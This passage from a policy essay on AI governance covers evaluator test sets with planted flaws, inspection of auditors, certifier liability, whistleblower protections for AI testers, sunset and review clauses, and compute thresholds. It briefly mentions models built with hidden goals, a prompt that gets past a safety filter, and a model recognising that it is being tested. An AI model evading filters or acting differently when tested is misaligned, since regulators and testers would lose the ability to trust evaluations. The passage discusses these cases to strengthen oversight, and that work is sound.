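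The AI equivalent is a set of models with planted flaws, like the hidden goal in Anthropic's experiment, mixed with ordinary models that have none. A regulator could require evaluators to find the flaws in at least 14 of 20 flawed models. An evaluator that catches 80% of flaws would pass about 91% of the time, and one that catches only half would pass about 6% of the time. With only ten flawed models and a pass mark of seven, the weaker evaluator would pass 17% of the time. Without the ordinary models, an evaluator could pass by flagging everything.

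Making 20 flawed models is expensive, though the regulator can reduce the cost by altering a smaller open model. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and nobody knows which. But the regulator could use the same set to measure whether different evaluators miss the same flaws, which is otherwise very hard to do. It could then pair evaluators whose mistakes differ.

### Inspecting the auditors

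Financial auditing offers the longest experience of inspecting private auditors who are paid by the companies they audit. After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which examines the working papers from some of each firm's audits. In 2024 its inspectors found that auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in about 39% of the audits examined, down from 46% the year before. The rate at the four largest firms was about 20%.

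These figures count faulty audits, so they don't mean that 39% of company accounts were wrong. An auditor can approve correct accounts without doing the work, just as an evaluator can pass a safe model after a bad test. The board also looks for risky audits, so its sample probably overstates how often auditors fail. Even so, the rates are high for an established profession with published standards and more than twenty years of inspections. AI evaluators have neither, so their work is unlikely to be better.

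Inspection can fail in the same way as evaluation. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, hired staff from the board and obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to review. It paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating in internal exams. If an AI regulator inspects evaluators by repeating some of their tests, it has to keep secret from the evaluators which tests it will repeat, and stop its inspectors from going straight to work for the firms they inspected.

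### When a certifier's mistake hurts somebody

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Hundreds of thousands of women received its implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved the company's quality system. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never inspected the business records or the implants. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010.

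PIP went out of business, so the women sued the certifier. Elisabeth Schmitt asked the German courts for €40,000. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the products, but must act once it has evidence that a device may break the rules. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim compensation, and Schmitt lost in the German courts. But in 2020 Germany's highest civil court accepted in a health insurer's case that a certifier could be liable to patients for neglecting its duties, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

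If a certifier has to act only when it suspects a problem, it has an incentive not to look for one. PIP's purchasing records would have given TÜV Rheinland grounds for suspicion. EU law on medical devices now requires a surprise inspection at least every five years. An equivalent rule for AI certifiers would require them to read raw transcripts and to test, without notice, the version of the model that customers use.

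Making AI evaluators liable for their mistakes has drawbacks. A hospital suing over patient records stolen with an AI model's help would have to show which model the hackers used, that its certifier was careless, and that a careful certifier would have stopped its release. Evaluators also have far less money than developers, so a small non-profit might stop evaluating dangerous models if one lawsuit could bankrupt it. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring notified bodies to carry liability insurance. A legislature could also cap damages and hold evaluators liable only if they ignored their own published methods or hid results, so that an honest evaluator fooled by a model wouldn't have to pay.

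## Whistleblowers and dissent inside the regulator or evaluator

An outside reviewer usually starts with the file, which can mislead if something was left out. Suppose a week before the imaginary referee approved Heron 3, one of its testers found a prompt that got past Calder's filter nine times out of ten. Her manager said the filter was outside the scope of the test and kept her transcripts out of the file. The notice still promises to suspend the approval if anyone shows a reliable way past the filter. A judge or a second laboratory reading the file would find nothing wrong, because only the tester, her manager and two colleagues know about the prompt.

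Insiders can also show that officials moved a threshold after seeing the score, or relied on a test they knew was invalid. A careful auditor might discover a moved threshold by comparing drafts, if they survive, but could not audit an unrecorded conversation in which testers agreed not to mention that the model had recognised the test.

An insider may be mistaken. For example, the manager may have already given the filter to another team without the tester knowing. Her report is most useful for helping an investigator decide which logs to request.

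### Insiders that AI laws leave out

A tester at an AI regulator who reports a hidden test result is accusing her own employer, so she needs somewhere else to report it. The new AI laws mostly protect researchers at developers, who can take such evidence to the regulator, while testers at the regulator have to rely on general employment law.

In the United States, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civil servants (The Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026), including CAISI's staff. Since 2012 it has also protected those who report censorship of research or technical information if, for example, the censorship breaks a law or creates a substantial danger. It doesn't protect people who only disagree with a policy. It also excludes the NSA, whose staff have separate, weaker protections, even though the NSA's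 director decides which models the government's framework covers.

A federal employee whose boss retaliates against them for whistleblowing can complain to the Office of Special Counsel and then to the Merit Systems Protection Board. President Trump dismissed the heads of both in 2025. Employees also have a right to talk to Congress, but little way to enforce it. The National Whistleblower Center's *Congress to Introduce Historical Whistleblower Protections For Federal Employees* (2025) describes a bill that would let them go to court if their agency punished them for talking to Congress.

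British law protects civil servants, including those at the AI Security Institute, who disclose a danger to health or safety or a breach of a legal duty. But few legal duties apply to the institute's testing, and the protection doesn't cover a disclosure that breaks the Official Secrets Act.

The EU's whistleblower directive binds the member states, so it protects staff at a national regulator but not at the Commission's AI Office. EU staff rules protect officials who report serious misconduct to their superiors or the anti-fraud office and, if nothing happens, to the European Parliament or a few other institutions. They don't protect officials who go to the press, and it isn't clear that leaving a transcript out of a file counts as serious misconduct.

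Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, note that a researcher at a private evaluation group is neither an employee nor a contractor of the developer whose model she tests. If she finds that the developer misreported her results to a regulator, the main federal bill on AI whistleblowers wouldn't protect her from the developer. The developer can't fire her, but it can cut off her employer's access to its models, which may worry her colleagues more. The paper proposes protecting anyone who has access to a private AI system under a written agreement, including organisations.

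Federal law already protects contractors' employees who report wrongdoing. In May the Senate passed a bill to extend that protection to reprisals ordered by federal officials, according to the Congressional Record (2026). The bill would help people at a firm that tests AI models for the government.

### Making a disclosure

The tester in the Heron 3 example should first write down what happened, with dates: the test run number, the model's fingerprint, how often the prompt worked, who decided to leave out the transcripts, and the reason they gave. She should separate what she saw from what she suspects. She should not copy the transcripts to her own laptop, because that could breach her contract or the law and would put a working attack on a less secure machine. She can instead tell an investigator where the originals are.

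Then she has to choose where to report the problem. Her manager's superior can act fastest and may not know about it, but reporting there gives everyone involved time to hide evidence. If her managers are the problem, or the approval takes effect tomorrow, she should go directly to an outside body, such as an inspector general or the national audit office. A lawyer can tell her which bodies the law recognises, because a report to the wrong one may not be legally protected.

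A whistleblower who reports anonymously can still be identified by what she knows. If only four people knew about the prompt, her manager will have a short list of suspects, and the access logs may shorten it further. Confidential reporting, in which the investigator knows her name and promises not to reveal it, protects her less from the investigator but makes it easier to ask her questions. As a compromise, the EU AI Office's whistleblower tool has a secure inbox through which people can follow a case and answer questions without giving their names, PPC Land reports. The tool accepts reports in any EU language from people professionally connected to the companies that the office supervises.

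The investigator should copy the logs before interviewing anybody, and then repeat the test. The manager who removed the transcripts should have no part in choosing the investigator. If the prompt still works, the referee can suspend the approval without waiting to find out why the transcripts disappeared. Assigning blame can take months, and the tester may be right about the filter even if they are wrong about the motive.

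Retaliation can be hard to prove, because an employer can nearly always find another reason for firing somebody. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* cites OpenAI's disputed firing of a safety executive. Much depends on who has to prove the reason, as in Anthropic's lawsuits. The EU directive presumes that any harm to a whistleblower after a report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. California and the federal AI bill first require the employee to show that the report contributed to the decision, then put the burden on the employer. Gitau and colleagues would also presume retaliation if the harm came within 90 days of the report.

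Even a strong retaliation claim can take years, while a foreign engineer who loses her job in the United States may have only 60 days to find another employer or leave. The federal AI bill's list of forbidden reprisals doesn't mention threats to a worker's visa. Speaking out can also put a worker's equity at risk. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth more than the rest of his family's assets. OpenAI dropped the terms after reporters published them.

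The rules on going public differ widely. The EU directive protects people who go to the press if the official channels have failed to act, normally within three months. It also protects them if they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent, or that an outside authority would probably retaliate or do nothing. American federal employees are protected even if they go straight to a reporter, unless a statute forbids the disclosure or the information is classified. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in favor of an air marshal who had revealed cuts to security on long flights, confirming that an agency's own secrecy regulation isn't enough to remove this protection. California's law for AI whistleblowers protects reports to managers and the authorities but not to the public, and the federal AI bill doesn't protect public disclosures either. An official at CAISI may therefore be freer to talk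 to the press than a developer's employee.

### The laws for AI insiders

The EU directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August. California's SB 53, which took effect in January, protects a narrower group. It also requires the largest developers to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports, send each whistleblower a monthly update, and tell their directors about reports at least every quarter.

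| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they can report | Main remedies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU whistleblower directive | Current and former workers, job applicants, contractors and suppliers' staff | Breaches of the AI Act and much other EU law | Each country sets them. | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers' employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or breaches of SB 53 | A court order and legal costs | In force |
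| Great American AI Act, section 113 | AI companies' employees and contractors | Breaches of federal AI law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs | Draft from June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Nobody | | None | Introduced in July 2026; under revision |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI companies' current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security weaknesses, and serious dangers that the company hasn't dealt with properly | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs | Introduced in May 2025; in committee |

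Most of the people who know about problems in frontier models work in California, not in the EU. An engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool, but the directive probably won't help her if she loses her job. SB 53 won't either, unless her job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. A programmer who sees a colleague delete a bad test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking but not of every danger.

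The same limit would have weakened section 113 of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June. According to the summary from Trahan's office, the section would have protected people who report "a violation of federal AI law". The rest of the draft would have created such laws, including duties to publish a safety plan and follow it. But an employee who reported a new danger that no rule covered would apparently have had no protection.

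The two representatives used the draft's sections on frontier models for the FRONTIER Act but dropped its whistleblower title. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation. That slightly overstates the problem, since members of the public, including employees, could send reports to the bill's confidential system for safety incidents. But nothing in the bill would prohibit an employer from firing an employee for doing so.

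It isn't clear that the revision will fix this. Trahan published a summary of an updated bill on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill's main change is to let stricter state laws survive, and mentioned no whistleblower title. The bill's text was still unpublished on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which lists whistleblower protections among the things the industry might trade for a national rulebook.

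Obernolte is also the House sponsor of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the Senate. Neither version has got past its committee. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that one senator can block, and the bill was still pending in early November. Congress has just begun its final three weeks, according to National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass by 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

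The bill is good, but it oddly protects a report of a serious danger only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond" to it. Gitau and colleagues object that no comparable federal law has this condition, and that an employer could point to any response, however feeble, as proof that the report wasn't protected. They are probably right that the clause would discourage people from reporting early, when a warning is most useful. They also want fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, that would be up to $50 million, compared with $1 million in double back pay for an engineer who lost a year's salary of $500,000.

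### How nuclear engineers dissent

Laws against retaliation start to work only after something has gone wrong between an employee and her employer. A regulator can also make disagreement an ordinary part of its work, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tried to do since about 1980.

An NRC engineer who disagrees with a draft can decline to sign it and can attach her reasons, which a manager must answer. If the agency has already taken a position, she can file a "differing professional opinion". A senior manager appoints a panel, normally of three people who had no part in the decision, and picks one of them from names the engineer suggests. The panel writes a report, the senior manager decides, and the engineer can appeal to the head of the agency's staff. She can also ask the agency to publish the case file.

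Michael Peck, who had been the chief inspector at California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, used the procedure in 2013. Geologists had discovered a new fault near the plant, and he argued that the reactors should shut down until the operator had shown that essential equipment could survive an earthquake on it. The panel disagreed, finding that an older analysis of a larger fault already covered the danger. Peck lost his appeal in September 2014, about 14 months after he first filed his objection.

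Staff file only a handful of these opinions a year. They seldom reverse the agency's decision, though some lead to smaller changes, such as clearer guidance. That could mean the agency is usually right or its panels are too deferential. The managers who appoint the panel often run the office that made the decision, and the panel members have to keep working there.

Staff also worry about their careers. When the NRC surveyed people who had used the procedure, most of the few who answered thought that their performance ratings had suffered. A 2018 agency study found that fear of reprisal was keeping some employees quiet. These perceptions may be mistaken, since a poor rating can have other causes, but they still affect whether people speak up. In 2016, seven of the agency's electrical engineers petitioned the NRC as private citizens, a route open to anybody, because they were worried about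 a flaw in the power supply of nearly every American reactor.

### David Graham and Vioxx

The Food and Drug Administration approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. A trial published the next year found that people taking it had about four times as many heart attacks as people taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck, the manufacturer, argued that naproxen was protecting the heart. The FDA added information about the risk to the label in 2002.

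David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug-safety office, then studied the records of 1.4 million patients of a Californian health insurer. High doses of Vioxx appeared to more than triple the risk of serious heart disease compared with a rival drug, and he concluded that nobody should take them. He later testified that in August 2004, as he was preparing to present this at a conference, managers pressed him to change his conclusions. He said the head of the office that approves new drugs had suggested the change because the FDA was not considering a warning against high doses.

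Managers are entitled to criticise a study, and FDA officials said they were doing ordinary scientific review. A study based on patients' records can easily mislead, because sicker people may choose a different drug, so a reviewer who asks for a better comparison group is improving it. But asking for a conclusion that matches the agency's policy reverses the process, because the study is supposed to inform the policy.

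Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004 because its own trial had found that the drug roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, not because of Graham's dissent. In November, Graham told a Senate committee chaired by Grassley that Vioxx had probably caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. The estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates from the trials to everyone who had taken the drug. Graham kept his job, and in 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order label changes and further studies for drugs it had already approved.

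He complained mostly about the agency's structure. The drug-safety office could only advise, while the office that had approved Vioxx decided whether to act on new evidence against it. Graham was not the only one under pressure. In a 2002 survey by the health department's inspector general, 18% of the FDA drug reviewers who answered said they had faced pressure to approve a drug despite their reservations.

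### What a testing institute could copy

An AI testing institute could most easily copy the right not to sign. Every tester who worked on a model could add a page to the file before the decision, as one assessor did for Heron 3, and an official outside the team could answer it. An institute that finishes its work in weeks can't wait 14 months for a panel, but three people could probably settle whether a prompt gets past a filter in five working days. At least one of them should come from outside, since the staff of a small institute all know each other. If it has the power, the institute could also pause the release when a dissent includes a reproducible result.

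An institute could learn from the FDA's experience and let someone other than the official who approved a model decide whether new evidence justifies withdrawing the approval. It could let its scientists publish their findings under their own names after a time-limited check for dangerous details. It could also have an outside body compare dissenters' ratings and promotions over the three years after their dissent with those of similar colleagues. With only a few dissenters, the comparison wouldn't prove much in any one year, but managers would know that someone was checking how dissenters were treated.

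Very little of this needs legislation. A private evaluator could adopt and publish the same rules. If a developer refused to let testers attach a dissent, that would be worth knowing.

### Leaks and grievances

Officials may fear that protecting disclosures will spread dangerous information, and the tester's prompt, for example, shouldn't be published. But the law can protect a report to someone with a security clearance without protecting publication. American law already does something similar for trade secrets. Someone who reveals one in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, to report a suspected breach of the law, is immune from a suit over it.

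People who lack a safe official channel may leak anonymously instead. A House committee made this argument for stronger whistleblower protections in 2012, hoping they would reduce "destructive disclosures that occur through anonymous leaks" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Bill to Strengthen Whistleblower Protections Advances*). The claim is plausible, though the committee had no way to measure how many leaks the protections would prevent.

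A whistleblower's report has to reach someone who can act on it, and the officials it accuses mustn't be able to stop it. In American intelligence agencies, an inspector general has 14 days to judge whether an urgent complaint is credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to Congress. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, although the inspector general had found it credible. Congress received it after a public dispute. An AI law could let the inspector general send a report directly to committee members and staff with clearances.

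Secrecy labels can also hide information that would be safe to release. In 2012 Lawrence Criscione, an NRC engineer, wrote to the agency's chair and sent copies to congressional offices. His letter said that a dam failure could flood the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina, and that the agency had known this for years. The NRC had kept much of this from the public for security reasons, and its inspector general investigated him for the disclosure. Prosecutors declined to charge him.

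Some employees will also present personal grievances as safety concerns. But NAVEX, a company that runs reporting hotlines for employers, finds that employers confirm a little under half of the reports they investigate, and a smaller share of the anonymous ones. The rate for AI could be quite different, because most of those reports are about workplace conduct rather than technical safety, and the employers are judging themselves. Still, if four in ten reports are right, they are worth investigating when one might be about a filter that doesn't work.

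Retaliation claims succeed less often, but a failed claim may still have had merit. Gitau and colleagues note that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under a 2002 law protecting people who report corporate fraud. It rejected many because the employee worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company, and Congress later changed the law to cover employees of subsidiaries.

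Claims are also likely to be few. The Federation of American Scientists cites a Senate estimate of about 2,000 complaints a year about reprisals and other forbidden personnel practices in the federal government, or roughly one for every thousand civilian employees. At that rate, an office with 140 staff, like the EU's AI Office, would receive one about every seven years. Staff who test dangerous models may well complain more often than the average civil servant, but even ten times that rate would mean one or two cases a year. The EU directive also requires member states to penalise people who knowingly make false reports, but it protects those who are honestly mistaken, as the tester would be if another team had already fixed the filter.

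## Legislative review, expiry dates and rival jurisdictions

If the tester is right about Heron 3's filter, the referee can suspend the approval within days. It can do much less if the mistake is in the law, which usually only the legislature can change. The legislature has to find out about the problem first.

### How a legislature learns that a law is wrong

Legislators can call officials to defend a rule at a public hearing. US congressional committees can also issue subpoenas, which legally require people to testify or hand over documents, but the majority party controls their use. The House members who wrote to Lutnick in June about the order against Anthropic's models could ask for answers but not compel them.

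Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will control its subpoenas from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the party and its allies plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Officials can still resist a subpoena for a long time. If one ignores it, Congress can ask for a prosecution, but the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to bring it. Congress can also sue, but lawsuits are slow. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021. AI companies have weaker legal grounds for refusing, so a committee may learn more from a developer than from the agency that tested its model.

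Legislators also need to know what to ask, so many legislatures have an auditor. The GAO, the US Congress's auditor, covertly tested four chatbots this year. It reports that agencies carry out roughly 70% to 75% of its recommendations within four years, though it can't force them to. The FRONTIER Act would add a yearly GAO report on the market for verification bodies.

A legislature can also commit in advance to reconsidering a law. A review clause requires a report on how the law is working by a set date, but the law stays in force unless the legislature changes it. A sunset clause ends a law or a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Legislators can repeal a law at any time without either clause, but they then need enough votes to defeat those who benefit from it.

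### The choices in a sunset clause

A legislature that sets an expiry date must first decide how long the law should last. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), sets three years for its main parts. Large developers would have a year to hire a verification body and would then need an audit every six months, so Congress would have about four audits of each developer to learn from, or fewer if it started work early. At OpenAI's recent pace, a developer would release about twenty versions in those three years. A longer period would give Congress better evidence about the rule, but by then the rule may no longer make sense.

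Drafters also have to decide which provisions expire. If a duty expires, companies can escape it by waiting. Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years in 1994, for example, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. Officials who want to keep an expiring power, by contrast, have to make the case for renewing it. An AI law could therefore put expiry dates on powers to restrict models and review clauses on duties to test them and report incidents.

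The June draft would end developers' duties to publish safety plans and report incidents after three years, along with licensed verification and a ban on state laws about how companies build AI models. The whistleblower protections have no expiry date. Each of the three expiry dates is in its own section, so Congress could renew the ban on state laws and let the federal duties lapse, leaving developers subject to neither state laws on how they build models nor the federal duties. A single expiry clause covering all three would prevent this.

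Someone also has to report before the vote. Under the draft, the director of CAISI would report every year from January 2028, suggest new definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", and list any gaps in the centre's legal powers. These reports would be useful, but the director would be reviewing a system he or she runs.

Finally, the law has to provide for what happens if nobody acts. Existing laws and the draft differ a great deal on this.

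| Law | What expires, and how often | Who reports first | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas sunset law | Whole agencies, usually every 12 years | The agency, then the staff of a legislative commission | The agency gets a year to close down. |
| Section 702, a US surveillance law | The power to collect foreigners' messages, most recently after two years | Intelligence agencies and a special court, partly in secret | The power lapses, but collection that the court has approved can continue for up to a year. |
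| EU AI Act | The Commission's power to change the computation threshold, every five years | The Commission | The power renews itself unless the Parliament or the Council objects. |
| Great American AI Act draft | Developers' duties, licensed verification and the ban on state laws, after three years | CAISI's director | All three end. |

### Did the deadlines produce scrutiny?

Texas has the longest record of using expiry dates to review agencies. Its Sunset Advisory Commission, which the legislature created in 1977, has ten legislators and two members of the public. An agency nearing its expiry date assesses itself in writing, the commission's staff investigate and publish recommendations, and the public can comment at a hearing. The legislature then has to pass a bill to keep the agency. By the commission's count, about 40 agencies have been abolished outright, many of them small licensing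 boards, and about 50 have been merged into others. More often, the review changes how an agency works, and the commission says legislators adopt about four fifths of its recommendations.

We can't tell from those numbers how much the deadline mattered, since legislators might have made some of the changes anyway, but clearly not every review ends in routine renewal. Other states had less success. About three dozen adopted sunset laws in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and Richard Kearney's 1990 survey found that around a dozen had since repealed or suspended them. The reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. Texas kept a permanent staff to do the reviews, which probably helped.

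A deadline also gives power to anyone who can block the renewal. In 2017 Dan Patrick, who presided over the Texas Senate, held up a bill to keep the state's medical board and several other licensing boards from expiring. He wanted a special session to pass a law on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor called the session, and legislators renewed the boards but did not pass the bathroom bill.

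#### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies also pick up messages Americans send to those foreigners, which the FBI can search. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on this collection, according to Michigan Public (2026).

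Congress passed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008 with an expiry date, and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2012 renewal changed almost nothing, and the 2018 renewal required a warrant for very few FBI searches of the collected data. The 2024 renewal tightened the rules for FBI searches considerably, after court opinions had revealed improper searches for information about protesters and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Scrutiny did increase, but it took 16 years and required those revelations as well as a deadline.

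The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, for the first time since it passed, after Congress failed to agree on a renewal. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Congress had extended the April deadline by ten days and then by 45. The House passed a three-year renewal with new penalties for illegal searches and monthly reviews of every FBI search for an American, but the bill also banned the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. The Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking it up. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218. According to International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, Democrats had refused to support the extension while Bill Pulte, a housing official, was acting director of national intelligence.

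Surveillance under Section 702 hardly changed when the law lapsed. A special court had approved another year of collection in March, and EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) explained that this approval would outlast the law. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, the new director of national intelligence, told a hearing in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, though he worried that communications companies might stop cooperating. The effective deadline is now 17 March 2027, when the court's approval runs out. A drafter who wants an expiry date to stop an activity must also end existing approvals.

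Voters also lacked the most important evidence. The same court ruling criticized the way FBI analysts searched Americans' messages, and the law required the government to publish it or a summary by 13 September. In late October, two senators complained that it was still secret. Meanwhile, the government had published seven fact sheets on the programme that didn't mention the court's findings. A sunset clause could guard against this by ending the power early if officials don't publish the required reports before the vote.

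Senator Mark Warner now thinks renewal of the intelligence law can pass this year only as part of a larger bill. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* describes a letter in which more than two dozen groups object to this approach because members couldn't vote separately on whether the FBI needs a warrant. In February, Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) had called the expiry a chance for Congress to take an active part in oversight. Congress did take it up, but disputes over an acting director and a digital currency helped decide the result.

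### Europe's Digital Omnibus

The AI Act relies mostly on review clauses. Article 112, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The Commission must also evaluate the AI Office by August 2028 and report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Act stays in force whether or not the Commission proposes amendments.

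The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first big revision, came before any of the major reports. It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the duties for high-risk AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to begin. It postponed those duties to December 2027 or later. The rules for frontier models stayed on their original timetable.

There is a good case that this was a correction. European standards bodies were late with the technical standards for high-risk AI, so companies would have had to comply with duties that nobody had spelled out. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request further standards without undue delay, and lets it drop duplicate duties only where other product-safety law protects people at least as well. It also added bans, which industry lobbyists had no obvious reason to want, on AI that makes sexual images of real people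 without their consent or images of child abuse.

But the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and ASML, had also called for a two-year pause in July 2025. The Commission proposed the Omnibus without a full impact assessment, and some of the changes have little to do with late standards. Companies used to have to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, but now they have to support staff in learning about it, without having to guarantee any particular level. The Omnibus also extended simpler paperwork from small firms to somewhat larger ones.

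The delay looks more like a correction and the weaker training duty more like a concession. Nobody can say what harm the concession will do, because the high-risk duties had not started and the Commission had no results to study.

### Colorado's rewrite

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies that use AI in decisions about jobs, loans or housing to take reasonable care against discrimination and to assess their systems' effects. Governor Jared Polis signed it with open reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes as based on notifying the people affected.

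On one reading, the state noticed that its law was unworkable and fixed it in time. The governor had expressed doubts publicly from the start, and businesses had complained for two years about the cost of the assessments. But EPIC, a privacy group, says the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The legislators were also under pressure unrelated to the law's merits. xAI and the Justice Department had sued, and a December 2025 executive order had threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

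The honest objections and the threats all pushed towards a weaker law, so we can't tell from the result which of them mattered. It would have been better to test the law on, say, the largest employers for a year and then compare their hiring with that of firms it didn't cover. Legislators who expect a law to need changing could include such a trial in it.

### A threshold between reviews

The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would apply to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations. A Commerce Department official would review that threshold at least every two years, and a change couldn't take effect until 180 days after its final publication.

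Suppose the bill becomes law on 1 January 2027, when it takes 10²⁶ calculations to train a model that can coach an amateur through making a pathogen. Training methods keep improving. In a 2024 study of language models, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months.

- By September 2027 a developer could train an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, half the threshold.
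- By the review in January 2029, it would need an eighth of the threshold, 1.25 × 10²⁵.
- If the official published a final change that day, it would take effect on 30 June 2029. By then about 7 × 10²⁴ calculations would be enough, a thirteenth of the original threshold.

Even at the study's slowest plausible rate, a halving every 14 months, the developer would need only about 30% of the threshold by the first review.

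The review wouldn't help anyway, because the official may only raise the threshold. Allowing increases makes sense because computing gets cheaper and ordinary models may come to use 10²⁶ calculations. But the bill also tells the official to choose a level that covers the models presenting catastrophic risk. If the evidence shows that this requires a lower threshold, Congress has to pass another law.

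The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would go out of date in the same way, and this model would fall below it around March 2029. But the Commission can lower the threshold, and it can designate a dangerous model that falls below it. American legislators could copy both powers. They could also require a review within 60 days whenever a test finds a dangerous ability in a model below the threshold, so that correction doesn't have to wait for a scheduled date.

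### One rule or many

People usually argue about preemption, where a national law displaces state laws, in terms of cost and consistency, but it also affects how mistakes come to light. If California requires safety plans and Ohio doesn't, researchers can compare what happens. If one state rejects a good idea, another can try it, and the first can change its mind. California's governor vetoed a frontier-safety bill in 2024, appointed experts to study the subject, and signed a different bill, SB 53, in 2025. New York and Illinois followed with their own. Under a single national rule, researchers can't compare states and states can't try ideas that Congress has rejected, so Congress has to notice its mistakes without that evidence.

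One argument against having many state rules is that one state's mistakes affect the others. Developers usually release the same model everywhere, so an unreasonable rule in California can hold it back in Ohio too. If fifty states can each add conditions, they would delay more safe models, just as several evaluators would if each could stop a release. State rules can also conflict. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Matt Schruers of the tech trade group CCIA, who pointed in a debate on 1 December to laws that demand age checks while restricting the data needed to do them. CCIA estimates that the federal government would gain about $600 billion from preemption through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI.

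The comparison is also less useful if states copy one another or give in to the same pressure. Utah's frontier-safety bill cleared a House committee without dissent this year but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, who said at the debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI", was among 203 state lawmakers who signed a letter against the three-year freeze in the June draft.

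Congress can preempt state laws with a ceiling, which stops states from adding requirements, or with a floor, which overrides weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in place. A floor lets a state address a danger that Congress missed, but it doesn't let a state relax a federal rule that is too strict. If states can correct only one of these errors, it should probably be the missed danger, since developers can lobby and sue over a strict rule.

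A federal floor creates disputes because it isn't always clear which law is stricter. Suppose federal law requires developers to report deaths within three days, and a state requires them to report near misses within 15. The state's deadline is looser, but its law covers more. Congress could avoid most of these disputes by comparing laws one duty at a time and letting both stand wherever a company can obey both.

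### From a freeze to a floor

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. A June 2026 discussion draft in Congress would shorten the freeze to three years and let states keep regulating how people use AI. Critics complained that model development matters most for safety, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

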